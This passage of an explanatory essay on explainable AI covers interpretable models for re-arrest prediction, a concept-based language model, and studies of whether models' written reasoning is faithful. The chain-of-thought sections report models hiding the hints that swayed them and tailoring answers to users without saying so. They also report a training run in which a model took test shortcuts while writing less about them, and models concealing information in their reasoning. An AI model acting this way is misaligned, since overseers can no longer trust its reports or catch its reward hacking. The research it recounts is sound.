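Rudin thinks a similar mistake led the news organisation ProPublica to accuse COMPAS of racial bias. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a further arrest. ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores and found that race made a difference even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that it does not seem to depend linearly on age. After they subtracted a nonlinear effect of age, the remaining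 scores did not necessarily depend on race. Because COMPAS is secret and they reconstructed it from outside, their work is better evidence that ProPublica's conclusion didn't follow than that COMPAS ignores race.

The objection is strong against copies of a whole model but weaker against explanations that claim less. "Without the missed payment you would have scored 80" is entirely true of the lender's formula, but it could not replace the formula. Rudin also argues that such partial explanations can leave out too much to be useful. In one example, a map of the pixels that led a network to label a picture "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for the label "transverse flute". The maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not how the network uses them.

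For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would therefore start with a readable model, whose calculation is its explanation. Rudin argues that this need not reduce accuracy much if the data are structured and the features are meaningful, like incomes and ages rather than pixels. One piece of evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data. Another is a 2018 credit-scoring contest in which entrants were told to build an opaque model and then explain it. A readable model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque entries.

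Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model, but acknowledged that some might exist. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) went further, saying that readers can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, which describes several tools of this kind, COMPAS starts from 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. It returns a score from 1 to 10. The company Equivant owns it and keeps the calculation secret. Rudin's alternative fits into three rules, applied in order:

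1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

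share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program eliminates many at once. For example, if the first five rules of a list already misclassify 30% of the people, the error rate plus the penalty for those rules is at least 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, however good the remaining rules are. Once the program finds a complete list with a total of 0.34, it can skip every list that begins with those five rules. For the Florida records, it found the best list and proved that it was the best in under a minute.

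Rudin reports that the three rules are as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County records. The rules are also similar to COMPAS in how often they predict an arrest that never happens and how often they miss one that does.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) compared COMPAS with a five-feature logistic regression on 1,000 cases from the same county. COMPAS was right 65% of the time and the logistic regression 68%. Members of the public, who read a short description of each person and learned after each guess whether it was correct, were right 64% of the time. About 48% of the people in these cases were arrested again, so always predicting "no arrest" would have been right 52% of the time.

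No method does very well here, partly because of the data. If two people have the same age, sex and record, and the police later arrest only one of them, no model that uses just those features can be right about both. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which presents the CORELS algorithm, uses such cases to prove a minimum number of errors for any rule list. The same minimum applies to a neural network that receives the same features.

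A short list of rules has practical advantages too. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone who read the three rules would see at once that they leave it out too. A shorter form is also less likely to contain a typing error. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of answers, about three-quarters of forms with 137 questions will contain at least one, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

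The tie in accuracy shows that a free public rule list can match COMPAS, a secret product, but it does not show that readable models can match large neural networks, because COMPAS is not a complex trained model. Experts designed it, and Rudin believes, based on its documentation, that people could read it if Equivant published it.

Models that are right about equally often can also differ in how well they rank people by risk. Lin and colleagues had two other sets of records with ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. Adding these facts barely changed how often their statistical model was right, but it improved the model's ranking of people by risk. The three rules only sort people into two groups, which is too coarse for an agency that can supervise only the riskiest tenth.

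### Many models that predict equally well

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. Among all the models that someone could fit to a set of data, the *Rashomon set* contains those that predict almost as well as the best one. It takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If f* is the best model in a family F, and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept, then

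Rashomon set = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε}

The lender's data can show how large this set may be. Suppose again that nobody has a loan or a missed payment, and that half of all borrowers rent and earn 30,000 euros while the other half own their homes and earn 50,000. Let H be 1 for owners and 0 for renters. The formulas 50 + I and 80 + 20H both give every renter 80 and every owner 100. Any weighted average of the two gives the same scores, so there are infinitely many equally accurate models. A network with a million weights could also produce these scores.

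Rudin suspects that real data often allow a large Rashomon set, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a model simple enough to read. If one model in a million were readable, a set of ten million would contain about ten readable ones. But this calculation assumes that readable models are as likely to be accurate as any others, which the two sides dispute. Rudin presents the argument as a theory of why accurate, readable models might be common, and warns that they may be hard to find even where they exist.

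The argument is most plausible when the outcome is hard to predict, as with re-arrest, because even the best models are only modestly accurate and many others come close to them. When the input nearly determines the answer, as in telling cats from dogs, a simple model that misses part of the pattern is less likely to match the best model's accuracy.

A large Rashomon set also limits what people can learn about the world from a readable model. If a renter asked why they scored 80 rather than 100, the answer would be their income under the first formula and their housing under the second. Each answer is completely faithful to its formula, but the data can't show which feature matters for repayment, because the two always go together. The choice of formula would still affect the renter, since after a raise to 35,000 euros the first would give 85 and the second would still give 80.

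One remedy is to examine many models in the set. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* fitted 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions to the Florida records to assess the importance of six features, particularly race. This gives a range of estimates for each feature's importance instead of one, but only for logistic regressions.

Rudin sees having many equally good models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. It also lets a company choose the explanation it prefers to give. If the lender required a score of 90, both formulas would refuse every renter. A lender who thought "because you rent" sounded bad could switch to the income formula and still refuse exactly the same people.

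### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Readable models differ a good deal. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. The explainable boosting machine did best when the task was to predict a number. It adds up a curve for each feature and can include joint effects of two features, much as the lender's formula does with missed payments and loans. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, was close behind.

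Among the other methods, linear formulas were less accurate when the true relationship was curved, as were decision trees when it was nearly straight. Symbolic regression was less accurate on large datasets, apparently because it kept producing very short formulas that missed finer patterns. For yes-or-no predictions, most methods performed similarly, and the researchers could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which would do best.

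Even within this group, making models easier to read had drawbacks. Adding squares and products of the features made linear formulas more accurate but much longer. A program that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long as one that builds an ordinary tree, and its trees were slightly less accurate. Billa and colleagues did not test any opaque models, so their results show how much the choice of readable method matters, but not how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one.

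Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, published in September, did make that comparison. They reported results for yes-or-no predictions as *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a model ranks cases. Take one person at random who had a further arrest, X<sub>1</sub>, and one who did not, X<sub>0</sub>. If r is the risk that the model assigns, then

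AUC = Pr(r(X<sub>1</sub>) ≥ r(X<sub>0</sub>))

A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Suppose a lender's model gave scores of 90 and 70 to two borrowers who repaid, and 75 and 55 to two who did not. There are four ways to pair a borrower who repaid with one who didn't, and the one who repaid has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. The 86% for the pneumonia network and the 77% for logistic regression were also AUCs.

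Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of opaque model, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees. They also fitted a readable additive model, which has one curve per feature and no joint effects. Finally, they rebuilt a predictor from the explanations alone. For SHAP, they averaged each feature's shares across many cases into a curve, then added the curves together without fitting anything to the outcomes.

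| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear formula | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

The additive model ranks 900 of every 1,000 pairs correctly, and the opaque models rank 917 correctly. This difference is small as a share of all pairs, but it means that the opaque models get 83 pairs wrong instead of 100, a reduction of about a sixth. That could matter in a hospital deciding which patients to treat first. The gap can also be much wider, as it was between the pneumonia network and logistic regression, although logistic regression is far from the best readable method available today.

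Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions. The lender's formula, for example, includes a joint effect of a missed payment and a loan. An additive formula cannot represent this effect, so the best additive version for the refused applicant's four cases was off by 1.25 points in each. Adding one term for the effect makes the formula exact, and it is still easy to read. An explainable boosting machine with a few joint effects might therefore close some of the 0.017 gap, but the study did not test one. However, 0.917 is an average over four kinds of opaque model, so a company that picked the best of them for each task could do better. The datasets for yes-or-no predictions were also small, with at most about 5,400 cases, and complex models may have a larger advantage on larger datasets.

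The figure for SHAP supports Rudin's position more than it first seems to. The SHAP curves contain most of what is needed to predict the outcome, but an additive model fitted directly to the data did at least as well, and its curves are exactly what it computes. The opaque models are more accurate because they use interactions, which the SHAP curves leave out. A company that uses an opaque model for its extra accuracy and then shows people these curves is not explaining where that accuracy comes from. This criticism doesn't apply to the SHAP shares for a single prediction, which still add up to that prediction exactly.

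An average over a handful of datasets can't settle which model to use in a particular case. Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The milder one would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. They would at least have to try readable methods, and a court or hospital could then judge whether the opaque model's accuracy justified using it.

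### Pictures, long lists and the meaning of "readable"

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to data whose features are already meaningful. A photograph is stored as pixels and a document as a string of words, and a short rule about the brightness of a single pixel would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better on images, and suggests building networks whose reasoning people can follow.

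One design adds a layer of *prototypes*, which are parts of training pictures that the network selects as typical of a category. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the new picture with its prototypes, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and predicts the category with the highest total of weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from. These comparisons determine the output, unlike an explanation added afterwards. But the network learns what counts as similar in layers that nobody can read. A person can see that it matched two heads without knowing whether it matched their colour, their shape or the blurred background behind them.

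Another reply is that simple types of model stop being simple when they grow. A list of 500 rules is no easier to grasp as a whole than a small network. Rudin answers that a large model can still give each person a short explanation. For example, a lender might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as a short credit history together with one bad debt. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that condition, which is a complete and true reason for the refusal. But it may not be enough for an applicant who wants a different outcome, because someone who also meets a second condition will be refused again after clearing the bad debt. An auditor would still have to read all the conditions.

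A model's type and size don't determine whether it is "inherently interpretable", so the term needs a separate test. In December 2025, Merry and colleagues proposed one that requires a verified account of each part and of how the parts combine. The three rules for predicting re-arrest should pass easily, because each rule states what it does and the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. The prototype network would fail until somebody could say what its measure of similarity responds to.

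The test still requires judgement. Merry and colleagues say decision trees pass because exactly one path through the tree fits any case. By that reasoning, a tree with a million paths would also pass, although an audience would learn no more from hearing that one path fits each case than from hearing that 10,000 features are added together. Someone has to decide whether a particular audience has learned enough, and a regulator could reasonably demand evidence of this from the people who are supposed to read the model.

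### A language model built from concepts

Until recently, hardly anyone had proposed a readable alternative to a large language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to build one at the company Guide Labs and published the results in August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters. They trained it on 1.2 trillion *tokens* (words and pieces of words), and then on another 150 billion.

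They first built a vocabulary for the explanations. A program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects such as politics to styles such as sarcasm. A second program then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

An ordinary language model ends with a layer that gives every possible token a score. Madsen and colleagues inserted a layer of concepts just before it, so that the score for a token y is a sum:

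ℓ<sub>y</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> φ<sub>c</sub>(y) + ρ(y)

Here, φ<sub>c</sub>(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder, which the concepts don't account for. Suppose the score for "goal" is 4.5, of which 3.1 comes from the concept "football", 0.6 from "news reporting" and 0.8 from the remainder. Switching off "football" at this layer would lower the score to 1.4. Anyone who can run the model can check this and use the same method to suppress an unwanted subject without retraining.

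Steerling-8B's training also makes it safer to test which words of the input mattered. The model learned by filling in text with some tokens hidden, so hiding a word to see how the output changes gives it a kind of input it was trained on. With an ordinary model, methods such as SHAP often have to use inputs unlike anything in the training data.

To measure how the concept layer affects efficiency, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, using amounts of computing that differed by a factor of about a thousand. The layer made the models slightly less efficient, but this effect did not grow with scale. Larger models also identified the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer has 4% of the parameters, and the team projects that it would have under 1% in the largest models.

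Steerling-8B's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the concept layer rather than from less training compute. The experiments with and without the layer are better evidence of its effect, but they don't show whether the penalty would stay small in models far larger than eight billion parameters.

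Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is transparent. The network beneath the concept layer is as hard to read as any other, so a user can learn that "football" raised the score for "goal" but not how the network detected football in the text. The labels can also be incomplete. A concept called "sports" might also encode information about gender, and its name would then mislead the reader even though the sum is exact.

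Equally accurate language models can also have conflicting explanations, like the lender's two formulas. Madsen and colleagues respond by deciding before training which concepts a model will use and how their contributions add up. Two models trained this way would explain their outputs in the same terms, but one might still attribute the same word mainly to "football" and the other to "news reporting".

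## Language models that state their own reasons

Few language models have a concept layer like Steerling-8B's, but any of them can give reasons for an answer in ordinary language. If those reasons were reliable, nobody would need a separate method to explain a language model's output.

### Before the answer and after it

A typical language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, including what it has already written, and scores every possible next token. A program picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

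Suppose a lender gives loan applications to a language model instead of a formula. The model outputs "refuse", and the applicant asks why. The explanation cannot have influenced the decision, because the decision came first. The model receives the application, the word "refuse" and the question, and writes text that fits them. If a clerk had changed "refuse" to "approve" before the applicant asked, the model might well have written reasons for approval.

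The lender could instead have the model write its reasoning first, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. In the notation of Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model M receives an input x, writes reasoning c, and then gives an answer y:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

The sign ~ means that the text on the left is a sample of what the model might write, given what follows the bar. The reasoning can now be a cause of the answer, but the network also receives the application, x, in the second step. The applicant's surname could therefore lower the score for "approve" even if the reasoning mentions only the missed payment.

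In both cases, the reasons come from the same learned function as the answer. Training adjusts that function so that its text resembles what people write or its answers score well, but doesn't normally compare the stated reasons with what happened inside the network. A stated reason is therefore another prediction, like the lender's 65. As Madsen and colleagues observe, it may be plausible without reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

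### Planting a hint

The standard test of stated reasons starts with a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model answers B. The researchers ask again, this time adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they take the hint to be a cause of the new answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The result is a rate:

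faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They swayed models' answers with an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the correct options, and the models' written reasoning did not mention these influences (as recounted in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

In 2025, Anthropic used six types of hint to test whether reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer, mention the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the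 models used hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and similar hints. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference. Young had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and a second system judge the same chains of thought. The second system first searched for keywords, then passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

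| Hint | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

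The two rates for the professor hint differ so much partly because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also much higher than in Anthropic's study (74.8% versus 39%). As an explanation, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition. A single faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as much as on the model.

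Some of the switches may also be accidental. With the hint about an earlier conversation, answers switched to the hinted option in 650 of 5,976 attempts. If adding any line of text changed 6% of answers at random, about a third of those changes would land on the hinted option, or roughly 120 switches. Reasoning that left out the hint would then be accurate in almost a fifth of the 650 cases.

Whether people learn about a hint also depends on which text they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,506 switched answers by where the hint was mentioned. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases.

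*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 models in situations closer to ordinary use than exam questions with planted hints. For example, a model had to respond to a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and also received information suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative. This information was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

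Gema and colleagues counted only chains of thought in which the model stated a decision to tailor its answer to the preference. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models that act as agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put a hint in the user's message probably overestimate how faithful their reasoning is in such work.

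The reasoning also did little to help detect this behaviour. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Its ratings had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.73 when it was given both the answer and the reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the AUC by at most 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

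### Unmentioned hints that work through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning can fail the hint test by being incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text can describe everything a network computes, so an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for evidence for D, write that evidence down and choose D because of it. The reasoning would then be a cause of the answer, even though it never mentions the professor.

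Researchers tested whether chains of thought that had failed the hint test still affected the answer by replacing each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of these chains in many settings, and for 60% with one small model and one type of hint. A further causal analysis found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that doesn't mention it.

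The researchers also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that its individual explanations are incomplete. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or about 89%, of mentioning it at least once in 16. An applicant receives only one explanation. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were in data tags or visual marks.

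The objection shows that a low rate in the hint test doesn't prove the written reasoning is irrelevant. But an incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one to a person who needs the missing part. If an applicant's surname led a model to focus on the missed payment, and the model then refused the loan because of the missed payment, the written reasons would be a real cause of the refusal but would still conceal the discrimination.

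### A penalty on written reasoning

Trying to solve the problem by training models to state better reasons can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the proportion of the model's shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

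*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any product. The 61% drop refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, the unmentioned ones would have increased from 112 to about 459, and the openly mentioned ones would have decreased only from 888 to about 801. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model writing less about shortcuts in general, for example by mentioning them more briefly.

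Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Training changes a model's parameters to lower the penalty, and this penalty depended on the words in the reasoning, so the model could lower it by writing different words while taking the same shortcuts. Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

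The same could happen whenever training scores an explanation by how it reads. If a lender trained a model to write refusal letters that bring few complaints, the training would reward such letters whether or not they were true. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Rewarding faithfulness directly would be better, but that requires a way to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that existing attempts train models on stand-ins for faithfulness, and that the improvements may disappear under a different measure.

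### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint test shows whether the reasoning mentions one known cause, but not how the rest of the computation works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When the model added 36 and 59, they found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised addition table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

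When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model described the method taught in school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a good justification because it shows that 95 is right, but it is false as an explanation of what the network did. The training data contain many examples of this method because people usually explain sums this way, but the model could not have learned how its own network adds from text that people wrote.

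To trace the steps, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the original model. Only a few of the second network's many units are active at a time, and each tends to respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For one prompt, the researchers drew a diagram of which units influenced which. They then strengthened or suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the diagram.

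This method is also post-hoc, and it is incomplete. The second network imitates the first imperfectly, so each diagram includes a part that nobody can interpret. The method doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. Each diagram covers a single prompt, and the researchers obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The checks can also require unusual conditions. According to a reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one check needed about four times the normal activity to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym.

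*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account of how language models add. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a procedure that resembles turning the hands of a clock. If we place the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, reported in May 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

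A table of last digits and a rotating hand both give 5 as the last digit of 6 plus 9. They could be different methods used by different models, or they could partly be different descriptions of similar methods. An account of a model's internals can be correct at one level of detail and leave open what happens at another.

Drawing such diagrams by hand is slow, and researchers are trying to check written reasoning more automatically. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate the network's internal state at each written token into words and train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning departs from that state. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They report that probes applied before a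 model had written any reasoning could predict whether it would use a hint, and did so as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

This suggests that the network's internal state already contained much of what determined the outcome before the reasoning began. But as Madsen and colleagues note, a probe shows that some information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. A probe is therefore good enough for flagging a possible problem, but less suited to explaining a prediction.

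### What stated reasons are good for

An explanation can leave things out and still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much it helps. A model decided, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar patients came from real records and differed from the original in at most two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

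gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. For the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, the gain was between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other language models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but the outsiders in this comparison were language models, not methods such as SHAP that run the model on altered inputs.

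Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five of the models making predictions got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Running the model on the second case revealed an inconsistency that nobody could have discovered from the explanation.

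Stated reasons also suit the way Miller describes people asking for explanations. An applicant can ask a language model why it refused them but approved their sister, and then ask follow-up questions. Any answer may be false, but if one names a change that would have led to approval, the lender can check it simply by running the model again with that change.

The case for written reasoning is strongest when a task is too hard to do without it. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs a token. It can add 36 and 59 within this limit, but to multiply two 20-digit numbers it probably has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text then serves as its working memory, so a person who reads it is following part of the real computation.

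How much a model's written steps affect its answer has to be checked for each kind of task. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. A loan decision may need very little calculation. If so, the model could make it without any written steps, and its written reasoning would be least dependable for the kind of decision that the law most often requires companies to explain.

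Even steps that the model needs may not be readable. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary to a human reader. Newer designs may also need fewer written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Networks of this kind run the same layers several times before writing the next token. They could then solve harder problems without writing down the steps, and their stated reasons for those answers might be no more reliable than Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

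## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can be true of the model and still be useless to the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and see what they do, and most papers on explainable AI don't report doing this. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a user evaluation or human feedback. Of these, 128 (0.7% of all 18,254) had tested their explanations on people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

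The real share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "experiment", "evaluation" and "interview" next to "human" or "user", but not "study", so it would not have counted a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a higher figure from a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, but even there only one in five had evaluated a method with users.

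Many of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers asked people little more than whether they found a method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one. People can answer yes to both questions and still make worse decisions with the explanation than without it.

### Small gains in accuracy

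More informative experiments measure decisions. Participants classify cases, for example by judging whether a text is deceptive. Some work alone, some see a model's predictions, and some see the predictions with explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 such studies from 27 articles.

The studies used different tasks, so a gain of five percentage points could be large in one and small in another. Haag therefore expressed each result as a *standardised mean difference*:

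SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual participants' scores typically are from their group's average. Suppose it is 12 percentage points. If people with explanations get 76% of the cases right and people without them get 70%, the SMD is 6 / 12 = 0.5.

| People with AI predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
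|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | about 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI predictions only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

When people receive predictions with explanations, most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, people given both would score about six points higher than unaided people and about one point higher than people given predictions alone. If accuracy also follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person given both would do better than a random unaided person 64% of the time, and better than a random person given predictions alone 53% of the time.

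Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, partly by checking whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, had dropped participants afterwards, or could have picked which results to report. In low-risk studies, explanations improved on predictions alone by 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

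A small benefit seems more typical of these studies than a mix of large benefits and large harms that average out to near zero. Haag's results varied more than chance would explain, but most of this variation came from five unusual comparisons. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with predictions alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately helpful or moderately harmful.

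The task may matter more. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about deception. The two tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could improve on what people managed alone. If a reader can already see that a film review is hostile, highlighting the word "dreadful" adds nothing. The paper suggests first testing how well people do without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

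Haag's measure covers only the share of cases that people classify correctly. It leaves out how long they take, how much effort they need, how confident they are and what they learn for later. Haag also excluded experiments in which people received explanations only after a task, and those in which people had to predict the model's output. The prediction experiments come closer to testing whether people understand the model.

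These studies also test only one use of explanations, which is judging whether to rely on a prediction. An explanation that leads a refused applicant to discover a missed payment wrongly recorded in their file has helped them, whether or not it improves a loan officer's accuracy. Counterfactuals are meant to help people get a different outcome, so a score of −0.02 at classifying cases is weak evidence against them.

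### Trust and appropriate reliance

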